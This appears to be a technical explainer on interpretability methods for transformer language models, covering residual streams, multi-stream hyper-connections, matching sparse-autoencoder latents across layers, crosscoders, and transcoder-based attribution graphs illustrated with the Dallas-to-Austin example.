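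For small changes, however, the routes' contributions do add up. Near x = 1, the first branch multiplies a change by −2 and the second multiplies it by 0, because its ReLU is inactive at −1. The four routes therefore contribute 1, −2, 0 and 0, for the correct total of −1. These multipliers apply only near x = 1, because the Jacobian varies with the input.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie introduced this view of image networks in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016). They studied the gradient, which describes the effects of small changes and is used in training to adjust the weights. In a network with 54 branches, more than 95% of the routes pass through 19 to 35 of them. But the gradient along a route shrank roughly exponentially with the number of branches on it, and almost all of the total gradient came from routes through 5 to 17 branches, which make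 up 0.45% of the routes.

A simple model in which each branch passes on a quarter of the gradient reproduces these figures. There are C(54, k) routes through k branches, so together they contribute in proportion to C(54, k)·(¼)ᵏ. This contribution is largest at about 11 branches, and routes through 5 to 17 branches supply more than 95% of the total. The shortest routes each carry the strongest gradients, but there are too few of them to contribute much of the total.

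Veit and colleagues added up the sizes of the gradients, which ignores any cancellation between routes. A training experiment that doesn't rely on this sum also supports their conclusion. A network that used only a random 23 of its 54 branches at each training step, and so had mostly short routes, reached an error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network. However, Littwin and Wolf (2016) argue in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* that the routes that matter are mostly short at first and become longer during training.

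Veit and colleagues found that removing a single branch from a trained network usually barely changed its accuracy, whereas removing any layer from a 15-layer chain reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. They concluded that the routes don't depend strongly on each other. But removing one branch may have little effect only because it is a small part of a long sum, and in ordinary transformers later layers can also compensate for a missing one. Kim and Lim found that language models depend on what groups of layers compute jointly, which is another reason not to treat the routes as independent.

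### Several streams side by side

Some recent language models replace the single residual stream with several. In these designs, called hyper-connections, each layer reads a weighted sum of the streams, computes one output and writes it back to each stream with a different weight. The streams also exchange some of their contents. With streams s₁, s₂, … and a layer f, the update is

u = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …
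new sᵢ = mᵢ₁s₁ + mᵢ₂s₂ + … + qᵢ·f(u)

where p, m and q are the weights for reading, mixing and writing. The model computes them anew for each token. For example, take s₁ = (1, 0) and s₂ = (0, 1), with reading weights of ½ each, so that u = (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the layer returns (1, 1) and writes only to the first stream, and each stream keeps 90% of its contents and takes 10% from the other. The new streams are (1.9, 1.1) and (0.1, 0.9). This design is a compromise between concatenation and addition, since the streams lie side by side but each is a running sum.

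The mixing weights multiply from layer to layer and can amplify the signal. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured amplification of up to 3,000 times in a model with 27 billion weights. To prevent this, they require the mixing weights to be nonnegative, with every row and column adding up to 1. Mixing then only averages the streams, however many layers there are. But averaging also makes interpretation harder, because it obscures where information came from. With the 90% and 10% weights above, any difference between two streams shrinks by a fifth per layer, to 11% of its original size after ten layers, unless new outputs restore it. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed *mHC* and uses the method in its *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) models.

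Tools designed for one residual stream don't work directly on models with several, because they take a single activation vector per token at each depth. A probe on one stream can miss information in another, and mixing between streams can restore a direction that was removed from one of them. Averaging the streams can cancel opposite contributions. Concatenating them keeps everything but brings back the problem of unequal lengths, and each layer processes only a weighted sum of the streams, with weights that vary by token.

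### Removing and restoring streams

To find out whether streams can replace each other, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a language model with 781 million weights and four streams. At one layer at a time, they set two streams to zero and measured the change in the predicted next-token probabilities. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. They then restored one of the two streams and calculated

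recovery = 1 − (KL with one stream missing) / (KL with both missing)

They kept the weights for reading, mixing and writing at their values from a normal run, so the model couldn't adapt by using the streams in different proportions. These are the averages over all layers:

| Streams removed | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84% | 59% |
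| 0 and 2 | 81% | 75% |
| 0 and 3 | 71% | 66% |
| 1 and 2 | 58% | 81% |
| 1 and 3 | 67% | 82% |
| 2 and 3 | 73% | 72% |

In every pair that included stream 1, restoring it helped less than restoring the other stream. Peng and colleagues emphasize the gap of about 16 percentage points between streams 1 and 3 because their activations were fairly similar. Streams with similar activations therefore aren't necessarily interchangeable.

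They interpret the high recoveries for streams 0 and 2 as redundancy, but this is less certain. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. Suppose two streams each shift the prediction by one unit in the same direction. Removing both streams moves the prediction by two units, and restoring one halves that change. This leaves a quarter of the divergence, so the recovery is 1 − 1/4 = 75%, even though neither stream can replace the other and the normal prediction requires both. This is only a rough benchmark, because removing half of the streams isn't a small change. The model was also weak, passing the researchers' knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts.

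Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, studied a far larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights, 43 layers and four streams. They calculated the effective number of streams in use as 1/Σp², where each p is one stream's share of the reading or writing weight. Equal shares give 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05 give 1.9. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing. Streams 0 and 1 dominated reading at most places in the first half of the model, but streams 2 and 3 dominated it in the second half. After the first layer, the average cosine similarity between streams was about 0.4, so they were not copies of each other.

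Zhao and colleagues also changed the weights and measured the effect on perplexity:

| Change to the model | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Keep the three largest reading or writing weights | 2.4–2.7% |
| Keep only the two largest | 12–14% |
| Stop mixing in the second half | 1.9% |
| Stop mixing in the first half | 41% |
| Fix mixing in the first half at its average | 0.2% |

The last row is encouraging for interpretation. Early mixing matters in this model, but its weights hardly need to vary from token to token, so a fixed matrix describes it well at each place.

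Other models use their streams differently. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* found that one dominant stream held most of the signal and the interpretable features, in models that Zhao and colleagues describe as having 120 and 360 million weights. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, added streams to existing text-search models. The streams stayed very similar when they all served the same training objectives, but diverged in the final layers when they served different ones. All the streams started as identical copies, which may partly explain their similarity. Interpreting a multi-stream model therefore requires measuring how that model uses its streams, because the design alone doesn't determine it.

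### Choosing among earlier outputs

Chen and colleagues proposed attention residuals, which replace the running sum with a weighted average of earlier outputs. Before each step, the model scores these outputs for the current token and turns the scores into weights with a softmax, as an attention head does for tokens. To save memory, a block version adds up the outputs within groups of layers and averages the group totals in the same way. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a language model that uses blocks of four transformer layers. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* that developers have trained models of around a trillion weights with each of the newer designs, using constrained hyper-connections in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and attention residuals in Kimi K3.

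Attention residuals seem to make interpretation easier, because the model calculates an explicit weight for each source. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested whether these weights show which sources matter. The test used a block model with 600 million weights and 200 prompts that listed pairs of items and asked for the partner of one of them. Javadov set the weights of one group of sources to zero, scaled up the others to compensate, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. These are the results for the inputs to the MLPs:

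| Source | Average share of the weight | Fall in log-probability when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Token's initial vector | 0.23 | 6.38 |
| Current block | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| Latest completed block | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.08 | −0.19 |

The source with the most weight did not have the largest effect. The initial vector had less than half the current block's weight but about five times its effect. Nearly all of the initial vector's effect was in the first third of the layers. The latest completed block had no detectable effect in either the MLPs or the attention steps, but this may only mean that other sources could supply the same information.

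Unequal vector lengths could explain part of the mismatch. The design normalizes the output vectors before it calculates the weights, but then averages the unnormalized ones. A weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 10 therefore contributes more to the average than a weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 1.

Javadov also loaded an ordinary transformer into the same software, which assigned it weights by a preset formula. The current block received 84% of the weight on average, regardless of the input text. These weights looked like the other model's but did not reflect anything the network had learned.

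## Following a feature from one layer to the next

A sparse dictionary describes one layer, so to follow a feature such as "French" through a network, a researcher has to find the latent that represents it in each layer's dictionary. Latent 500 in one layer has no special relation to latent 500 in the next, because each dictionary is trained separately from random starting weights. Even two dictionaries for the same layer can share fewer than half of their latents, so some of the apparent differences between layers come from the dictionaries rather than the network.

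### Matching latents

The simplest method matches each latent in one layer to the latent in the next layer whose direction has the highest cosine similarity with its own. The method assumes that a feature keeps roughly the same direction from layer to layer. Several latents may be matched to the same one in the next layer.

*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) instead looks for the one-to-one assignment with the smallest total squared distance between paired latents. For directions of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2·cosine, so this is also the assignment with the largest total cosine. The method assumes that both dictionaries have the same size and that every latent has a counterpart. If one feature disappears and an unrelated one appears, the method may pair them.

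The two methods can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose a layer has three latents with directions in a plane, at angles of 0, 30 and 90 degrees, and the next layer represents the same three features with every direction turned by 20 degrees. The cosines are:

| | b₁ (20°) | b₂ (50°) | b₃ (110°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ (0°) | 0.94 | 0.64 | −0.34 |
| a₂ (30°) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| a₃ (90°) | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

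Nearest cosine pairs both a₁ and a₂ with b₁ and leaves b₂ unmatched. In this example, the one-to-one assignment correctly pairs a₁ with b₁, a₂ with b₂ and a₃ with b₃, for a total of 2.82. But nearest cosine would be right if b₁ responded to both a₁ and a₂ and b₂ were new. The same table could describe either case, so we can't tell them apart from the directions alone.

Vector length matters too, since activation vectors tend to get longer with depth. Balagansky and colleagues used dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 that have a learned threshold for each latent, and these thresholds grow with the activations. The researchers therefore multiplied each latent's direction by its threshold and divided its encoder weights by the same number. This leaves the dictionary's output unchanged but lets the distances between latents reflect the real scale of each layer. A language model that compared descriptions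 of the matched latents rated these matches better than those made without the rescaling.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, later compared the methods on one pair of layers in Gemma 2 2B. They used the matched latents to predict the next layer's activation, and matching by highest cosine similarity explained more of the variance than one-to-one assignment.

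Optimal transport allows a latent to have several partners in different proportions. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, give each latent a mass, its share of the dictionary's total squared activation, and find the optimal way to move all the mass from one dictionary to the other. For example, one dictionary might have a latent for cities with a mass of 0.4, while the other has a latent for American cities with a mass of 0.3 and a latent for other cities with a mass of 0.1. Transport sends three-quarters of the first latent's mass to the American latent and one-quarter to the other, whereas a one-to-one assignment could match the first latent to only one of the two. However, transport assumes that all the mass must go somewhere, so even a new feature receives a partner.

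Suvorikova and colleagues compared dictionaries for the same layer. Their method might also work between layers, because it can compare two latents by how often they are active together, which doesn't require the layers to share coordinates. They prove that this measure can give the opposite result from the cosine between the latents' directions. Two latents can have the same direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together.

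### How many latents persist

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, measured the share of each layer's latents that had no match in the next layer, where a match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. In GPT-2 small, this share was 86.8% in the first layer, 16.0% in the second and 30 to 40% in later layers. In Gemma 2 2B, it was 82.8% in the first layer, 51.9% in the second and less than 5% in later layers.

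A threshold of 0.3 is low. Two directions with that cosine are 73 degrees apart, so a feature may change a great deal and still count as a match. But the threshold is well above chance. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and these dictionaries have 24,576 latents, so the best match for a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.15. In Gemma 2 2B it would be about 0.08. The break after the first layer is striking because most latents there have no match even at this low threshold. The high persistence in later layers is less informative. These figures aren't comparable with the shares of latents that matched between training runs, where the threshold was 0.7.

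Cho and colleagues also compared the 50 main directions of neighbouring dictionaries as a group. Their score is 1 if the two groups span the same subspace and 0 if they are perpendicular. Between the first two layers, the score was 0.26 in GPT-2 small and 0.23 in Gemma 2 2B. Two random groups of 50 directions would score about 0.22 in GPT-2 and 0.12 in Gemma, so GPT-2's main directions change almost completely between these layers. After that, GPT-2's score stays above 0.9. Gemma's score averages only 0.51 in the later layers, even though nearly every latent there has a match.

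According to Cho and colleagues, the first layer differs because it mostly represents which token is present, before attention has brought in information from other tokens. In GPT-2 small, 91% of the latents that respond to a single word are in the first layer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because only 331 of the layer's 24,576 latents are of this kind, and they persisted better than the others. In Gemma, single-word latents are spread over many layers, but the break is just as sharp.

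Other evidence suggests that early layers rewrite the stream. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a 12-layer model of the GPT-2 small design and added new vectors to its stream at different depths. A vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the end of the model, while one added in the last third kept up to eight-tenths.

Latents with matching directions can differ in meaning. In Gemma 2, Balagansky and colleagues found that almost no matched pairs in the early layers had the same description, and the number began to rise only after the tenth layer. By Cho and colleagues' measure, most latents in the same model already persist several layers earlier. The two studies matched latents differently, but the gap suggests that a cosine above 0.3 is a poor sign of shared meaning. Much stronger matches are more reliable. In GPT-2 small, the descriptions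 of the most persistent pairs had an average similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.16 for the least persistent.

The poor matches between early layers may be partly due to the dictionaries. Balagansky and colleagues point out that the number of active latents varies widely between the dictionaries they used for these layers, so neighbouring dictionaries may divide similar activations in different ways.

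### Why directions drift

Later layers can change a feature's direction in the residual stream by adding other vectors whenever the feature is present. Suppose the third layer adds (1, 0) for "French". If the fourth layer adds (0, 1) in response and the fifth adds (0, 2), the feature's direction becomes (1, 1) and then (1, 3). Its cosine similarity with the original direction falls to 0.71 and then to 0.32, although no layer has removed the original (1, 0).

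Some of this drift looks like a rotation of the whole space. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes two recent ways to measure it. Bhattacharya and Kolli split the change from each layer to the next into a rigid rotation and a remainder. Fernando and Guitchounts analysed the Jacobian of each layer and found that rotation dominates in early layers and fades in late ones. If every feature rotated together, as in the example of three latents, a researcher could reverse the rotation and then match features by nearest cosine without error.

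But one rotation per layer doesn't seem to be enough. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) tested this on the vectors that neurons write to the stream, by checking whether each vector favoured recognizable tokens when passed through the model's final output step. The vectors of 38.7% of neurons did, and this rose to 65.3% when each vector could also be read after a coordinate change learned for that neuron. In one middle layer, the figure rose from 15% to 73%. Some of the gain may be due to chance, because a second attempt at reading each neuron can only raise the count. The neurons in a layer needed different coordinate changes, and a single change for the whole layer made some easier to read and others harder. In the final layer, only about 10% were readable with or without a coordinate change.

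Ignoring the change of coordinates between layers can hide real connections. Oskin measured how well the vectors that some components write agree with what later components respond to. The correlation was −0.02 when he described the written vectors in the coordinates of the model's output and what the later components respond to in the coordinates of their own layer. It was 0.28 when he described both in the coordinates of the later components' layer.

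Oskin also tried to prevent the rotation during training. One version of the model had an extra learned rotation after every layer, trained to cancel the layer's own rotation. Its perplexity became about ten times worse, and the measured rotation increased. A gentler version rewarded each layer for predictions close to the final ones. The rotation angle stopped shrinking at about 14 degrees, and at the strongest setting the model's score on a test of predicting the last word of a passage fell by up to 48%. The only setting that did no harm left the rotation almost unchanged.

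Oskin concludes that the rotation is probably useful to the network, but the experiment is weaker evidence for this than it may appear. An extra rotation shouldn't by itself limit what a network can compute, since the next layer's weights can compensate for it, so the damage may come from a training procedure that worked badly. Three of the eight ordinary models that Oskin trained also failed to reach normal quality. The experiment does show that these two ways of keeping directions fixed reduce model quality too much to be useful.

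### Tracing where a feature comes from

Laptev and colleagues used nearest cosine to classify the origin of each latent in the stream after a layer. They compared its direction with three other dictionaries: one for the stream before the layer, one for the output of the layer's MLP and one for the output of its attention step. The highest cosine in each gives four cases:

| Match in the earlier stream | Match in the MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
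|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | The layer passed the feature on |
| Strong | Strong | The layer modified an existing feature |
| Weak | Strong | The layer created the feature |
| Weak | Weak | Unexplained |

Repeating this layer by layer gives a flow graph, such as one for particle physics that runs through all of Gemma 2 2B. In layer 7 of that graph, a latent for particle-physics measurements has a cosine of 0.82 with an MLP latent for datasets and classification, and 0.30 with a latent for dark matter in the earlier residual stream. Laptev and colleagues interpret this as the MLP adding the idea of data to an existing physics feature. However, a cosine of 0.30 is weak and would barely count as a match by Cho and colleagues' standard.

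Laptev and colleagues checked the classification by looking at which of the matched predecessors were active at the same time as the latent. The most common result was that none were active. They then removed active predecessors to see whether the later latent switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest, so cosine similarity is some evidence of a causal link. But they usually had to remove all the active predecessors to switch the latent off, and even then it often stayed on. Matching by direction therefore misses some of the ways a feature reaches a layer, likely including attention bringing in features from other tokens.

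Flow graphs can suggest explanations for odd behaviour. Earlier researchers had found that strengthening a latent for London made the model write about fashion. In the flow graph, that latent's predecessors in earlier layers are about fashion, which is a plausible explanation. But with 26 layers to search, it is also easy to find an explanation that fits once the behaviour is known.

### One dictionary for several layers

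A crosscoder avoids matching by using the same latents for every layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. It computes one set of latents from all the layers' activations h₁, h₂, … and rebuilds every layer from them:

z = ReLU(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + … + b)
ĥₗ = Dₗz + cₗ, for each layer l

Each latent in a crosscoder has one value but a separate direction in every layer. Suppose the feature "French" has the direction (1, 0) in one layer and (0.6, 0.8) in the next. At strength 2, its activations are (2, 0) and (1.2, 1.6). Separate dictionaries for the two layers need one latent each, and the cosine between the latents' directions is 0.6. A crosscoder needs only one latent, with the value 2. It treats two features as the same if they are active on the same inputs, whatever their directions.

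A crosscoder is close to an ordinary SAE trained on the layers' concatenated activations, but its sparsity penalty multiplies each latent's value by the sum of the lengths of its directions in all the layers. This makes the loss comparable with the total loss of separate SAEs for each layer. Lindsey and colleagues also scaled each layer's activations before training so that layers with long vectors would not dominate.

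A crosscoder can need far fewer latents than separate dictionaries for each layer. Lindsey and colleagues give an example in which two features are present in five successive layers and combine into a third, which is present in the last three of those layers. Separate dictionaries describe these three features with 13 latents, most of them copies, while an ideal crosscoder uses three.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this on a model with 18 layers. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a clearly lower loss than 18 separate SAEs, so the layers share a lot of structure. But every latent in a crosscoder has weights for every layer, which increases the computation needed for training. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss. In a variant that takes less computation, each latent reads one layer and writes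 to that layer and all later ones. This variant needed three to four times as many latents to do as well as the full crosscoder.

Most latents were strongest in one layer and gradually weaker before and after it, and many had long direction vectors in most layers. A latent's direction was much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but it drifted substantially even between layers where the latent stayed strong. In another crosscoder, which covered the stream before an MLP and the MLP's output, latents shared by both often had quite different directions in each. The drift may therefore occur because MLPs pass on many features with the same content but new directions. Lindsey and colleagues present all of these results as preliminary.

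### Which layers a crosscoder reads

A latent can have long directions in many layers but depend mainly on a few of them, as Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) showed in *fmxcoders*. They trained crosscoders on eight layers in the middle of each of four language models, set the input activations to zero for one layer at a time, and measured how much each latent changed. They then divided the sum of the eight changes by the largest, which gives a score between 1 and 8. For example, changes of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, with none for the other four layers, give 1.6/0.8 = 2. The average score was about 2, while the same calculation with the lengths of the directions gave more than 7.

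A latent can read few layers and still work correctly. If a feature persists unchanged through eight layers, a latent can read it from one of them and correctly rebuild it in all eight. Lindsey and colleagues tried a variant that needs less compute and works this way by design. However, the score does show that the lengths of a latent's directions don't indicate which layers it depends on.

Separate evidence suggests that these crosscoders worked poorly. They rebuilt activations less accurately than separate SAEs in all four models, and in three of them their latents were worse at identifying properties such as topic, profession and programming language. This doesn't contradict the lower loss that Lindsey and colleagues found for crosscoders, because their crosscoder had as many latents as the separate SAEs combined. Demou and colleagues used the same settings for both methods, which would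 give each SAE as many latents as the crosscoder had for all eight layers.

Demou and colleagues made two changes. They tied each latent's weights in different layers together, so that training could no longer adjust every layer independently. They also hid 5% of the layer activations at random during training but still required the crosscoder to rebuild them. These are the average scores (F1, out of 100) on six classification tasks:

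| Model | Separate SAEs | Crosscoder | Tied weights | Tied weights and hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Tying the weights and hiding layers made latents depend on more layers only when combined, roughly doubling the average to about 4 in Pythia-410M. But tying the weights alone gave the best classification scores, so the improvement on these tasks didn't come from depending on more layers. Hiding layers also favors latents that read the same feature from several layers, which is possible for any feature that persists. A latent's dependence on many layers therefore doesn't show that the network builds the feature across them.

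The combined version found more latents with a recognizable meaning. In Gemma 2 2B, a language model acting as judge counted 3,319, compared with 405 for the standard crosscoder. The latents that depended on many layers included ones for American states and for verbs of advocacy, while those that depended on one layer included detectors for digits and closing brackets. Each version was trained only once per model, and Demou and colleagues consider the judge, a small model, unreliable at distinguishing meaning from grammar.

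Crosscoders can also be applied to two models instead of several layers. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that latents exclusive to one model tended to be polysemantic and active on many inputs. Latents that appear in only one layer may have the same problem, although the study didn't cover them.

### Persistent, strengthened or joint

A crosscoder latent that spans several layers can represent three different situations. Take two layers that each add a number to the stream along one direction, and a feature for French legal texts:

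- The feature persists. Layer 1 adds 1 for French legal texts and layer 2 adds nothing, so the stream holds 1 after each layer.
- The feature gets stronger. Layer 2 detects the 1 and adds another, so the stream holds 1 and then 2.
- The feature exists only jointly. Layer 1 adds 1 for French legal texts and also for recipes. Layer 2 adds 1 for French legal texts and also for sports reports. The stream again holds 1 and then 2 for French legal texts, but only the total of 2 identifies them.

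The joint case, superposition across layers, is plausible in a transformer because neighbouring layers read nearly the same residual stream and can work almost in parallel. A dictionary trained on either layer's output alone would contain a latent that responds to two unrelated kinds of text, but one trained on the residual stream after both layers could find the feature.

Lindsey and colleagues saw many latents that grew gradually over several layers. They note that this fits with layers representing a feature jointly, but that one layer could equally be creating the feature and the next amplifying it. A persistent feature can also appear to shrink when the growing residual stream is scaled to a fixed length.

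Other observations could tell the cases apart. The last one in this table requires an intervention, in which a researcher subtracts layer 1's contribution from what layer 2 reads but leaves it in the stream:

| Observation | Persistent | Strengthened | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does layer 2's own output vary with the feature? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does layer 1's output alone identify the feature? | Yes | Yes | No |
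| Does layer 2 still add its part if it can't read layer 1's? | It adds nothing | No | Yes |

Real features may combine these cases. For example, layer 2 may both amplify what it receives from layer 1 and add something new. The answer to the second question also depends on the decoder, since a stronger decoder might use the rest of layer 1's output to separate legal texts from recipes.

It is unknown how many features a network could store jointly across its layers. Shi and colleagues found no published capacity bound for this case in their September 2026 survey. The existing bounds apply to one activation vector of width d, and replacing d with the combined width of all the layers would need further argument. A researcher can place the vectors from all the layers side by side and decode them together, but each layer of the model receives only the current sum.

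## Tracing a computation through several layers

Matching latents between layers shows where a feature is, but not what produces it. If a latent for "say Austin" becomes active late in a model, a researcher wants to know which earlier latents activated it and how strongly. SAEs don't show this directly. One SAE can describe the activations before an MLP and another the activations after it, but a latent in the first affects a latent in the second through thousands of neurons, and the size of that effect changes with the input.

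### Transcoders and direct links

A transcoder avoids this problem by standing in for the MLP. It reads the MLP's input, x, and learns to predict the MLP's output, y:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)
y ≈ c + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …

An SAE has the same formulas but rebuilds the vector it reads. Each transcoder latent has an input vector e and an output vector v. Its output goes into the residual stream, where a later latent can read it without any neurons in between. The direct link from latent s to a later latent t is therefore

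link = zₛ × (vₛ·eₜ)

The dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights, while the value zₛ depends on the text.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and a later latent, "say Austin", has the input vector (1, 1) and the constant −2. With c = 0, its inputs might be:

| Source | Value | Vector | Link to "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" latent | 2 | (1, 0.5) | 2 × 1.5 = 3 |
| "capital" latent | 1 | (0, 2) | 1 × 2 = 2 |
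| Token's initial vector | – | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 |
| Transcoder's error | – | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.1 |

The links add up to 4.6, and the constant lowers this to 2.6, which is the latent's value. Without "Texas" the total would be 1.6 − 2 = −0.4, and ReLU would set the latent to 0. The last row accounts for the transcoder's error, since the transcoder predicts (2, 3) for the MLP's output but the MLP produces (2.2, 2.9). As with any split of the residual stream, the links in a real model are exact only at the scale measured on that text.

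### Latents that write to several layers

When each layer has its own transcoder, the same feature often appears many times. Because the residual stream grows with depth, later layers have to write a feature again to keep it from fading. A path through the model may then consist mostly of latents that pass the same feature along.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) shortened these paths with cross-layer transcoders. Unlike a crosscoder latent, which can read the stream at several layers, a cross-layer transcoder latent reads it at one. It has a separate output vector for the MLP in that layer and for each later MLP. The predicted output of an MLP is the sum of the contributions from all latents in its layer and earlier layers. Training minimizes the total prediction error across all layers plus a sparsity penalty.

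The link between two latents now uses the sum of the output vectors for the layers between them. If a latent of value 1 writes (1, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) to three successive MLPs, the sum is (2, 0.5). The first latent's link to a fourth-layer latent with input vector (1, 1) is then 2.5.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on a small research model with 18 layers and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest for the small model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. They estimate that training one with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, and that one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours.

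Errors also build up across layers. When the largest transcoder replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model at once, the most likely next token stayed the same for only half of the test prompts. The test used prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest ones.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes one prompt and one output. Its nodes are active latents, the tokens' initial vectors, errors and possible output tokens, and its links are the direct effects calculated above. Ameisen and colleagues build one as follows:

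1. Run the original model on the prompt and record the attention weights and normalization scales. Freezing them at these values makes attention and normalization linear.
2. Run the transcoder on the recorded activations to find the active latents, usually around a hundred per token.
3. Subtract the predicted output of each MLP from its real output. The difference becomes an error node for that layer and token.
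4. Calculate the links into each active latent and into the output, including links that pass through attention heads from earlier tokens.
5. Remove the nodes and links with little influence on the output.
6. Group latents with similar roles by hand, label the groups and test the result by intervening on the original model.

Frozen attention makes the links between tokens easy to calculate. If a head gives an earlier token a weight of 0.5 and copies its vector unchanged, a "Texas" latent at that token contributes 1.5 to "say Austin", half of the 3 it would contribute at the current token.

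The error nodes make the graph's totals match the original model exactly on this prompt. They have no incoming links because the transcoder doesn't show where the errors come from, so a path traced backwards ends when it reaches an error node.

Removing weak nodes and links from a graph typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 links, and lowers the share of behaviour it explains by about 20%. The pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes.

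### How much of the computation a graph covers

To measure influence along whole paths, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the links and rescale the weights of the links into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the rescaled weights of its links. If the output receives 60% of its input from one latent and 40% from an error, and the latent receives 75% from the prompt's tokens and 25% from another error, then the paths from the tokens through the latent to the output have a combined strength of 60% × 75%, or 45%.

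- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt without meeting an error. Here it is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.
- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that does not come from errors, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. Here the output has weight 1 and the latent has weight 0.6, so the score is (1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.75)/1.6 = 0.66.
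- The average path length is the number of links from the prompt to the output, with stronger paths counting more. Here it is 2.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of transcoder with graphs for the 18-layer model, each with 10 million latents in total:

| Measure | Prompt | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.61 | 0.37 |
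| Completeness | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average path length | "Zagreb:Croatia :: Copenhagen:" | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so the cross-layer transcoder explains single steps only slightly better. Its main advantage is probably that it needs fewer steps. If it explains 80% of the input at each step, it explains 0.8^2.3, or 60%, over a path of 2.3 steps. With 78% per step and a path of 3.7 steps, the total explained is 40%. This is a rough check, since the path lengths come from a different prompt, but the results are close to the two replacement scores.

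Shorter paths can also hide real steps. For the Copenhagen prompt, the per-layer graph had a path of seven "Copenhagen" latents in a row, which the cross-layer graph reduced to latents in the first layer. The per-layer graph also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforcing each other from layer to layer, and if the model really works this way, the cross-layer graph omits that interaction.

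A transcoder could reproduce every MLP output in its training data by a different method from the model's, so the graphs need to be tested on the model itself. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed latents one at a time and measured how much later latents changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. They also compared how a disturbance spreads through the model and through a stand-in that combines the transcoder with the recorded errors and frozen attention. The two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later but agreed much less over many layers, so the graphs are more reliable over short distances than long ones.

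Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. When attention is frozen, intervening on a latent changes its direct targets by almost exactly the amount shown in the graph, because both calculations use the same vectors. The effects on later latents and on the output provide the informative test of the graph.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorized a connection between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out that the state is Texas.

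In the graph, "Dallas" latents activated "Texas" latents, which combined with "say a capital" latents to promote "say Austin". The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the "Dallas" group reduced the activity of the "Texas" group but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

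Lindsey and colleagues then took the "California" latents from a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not produce California's capital. However, the researchers had to choose how strongly to change the latents, and they usually suppressed latents by setting them to negative multiples of their original values instead of zero.

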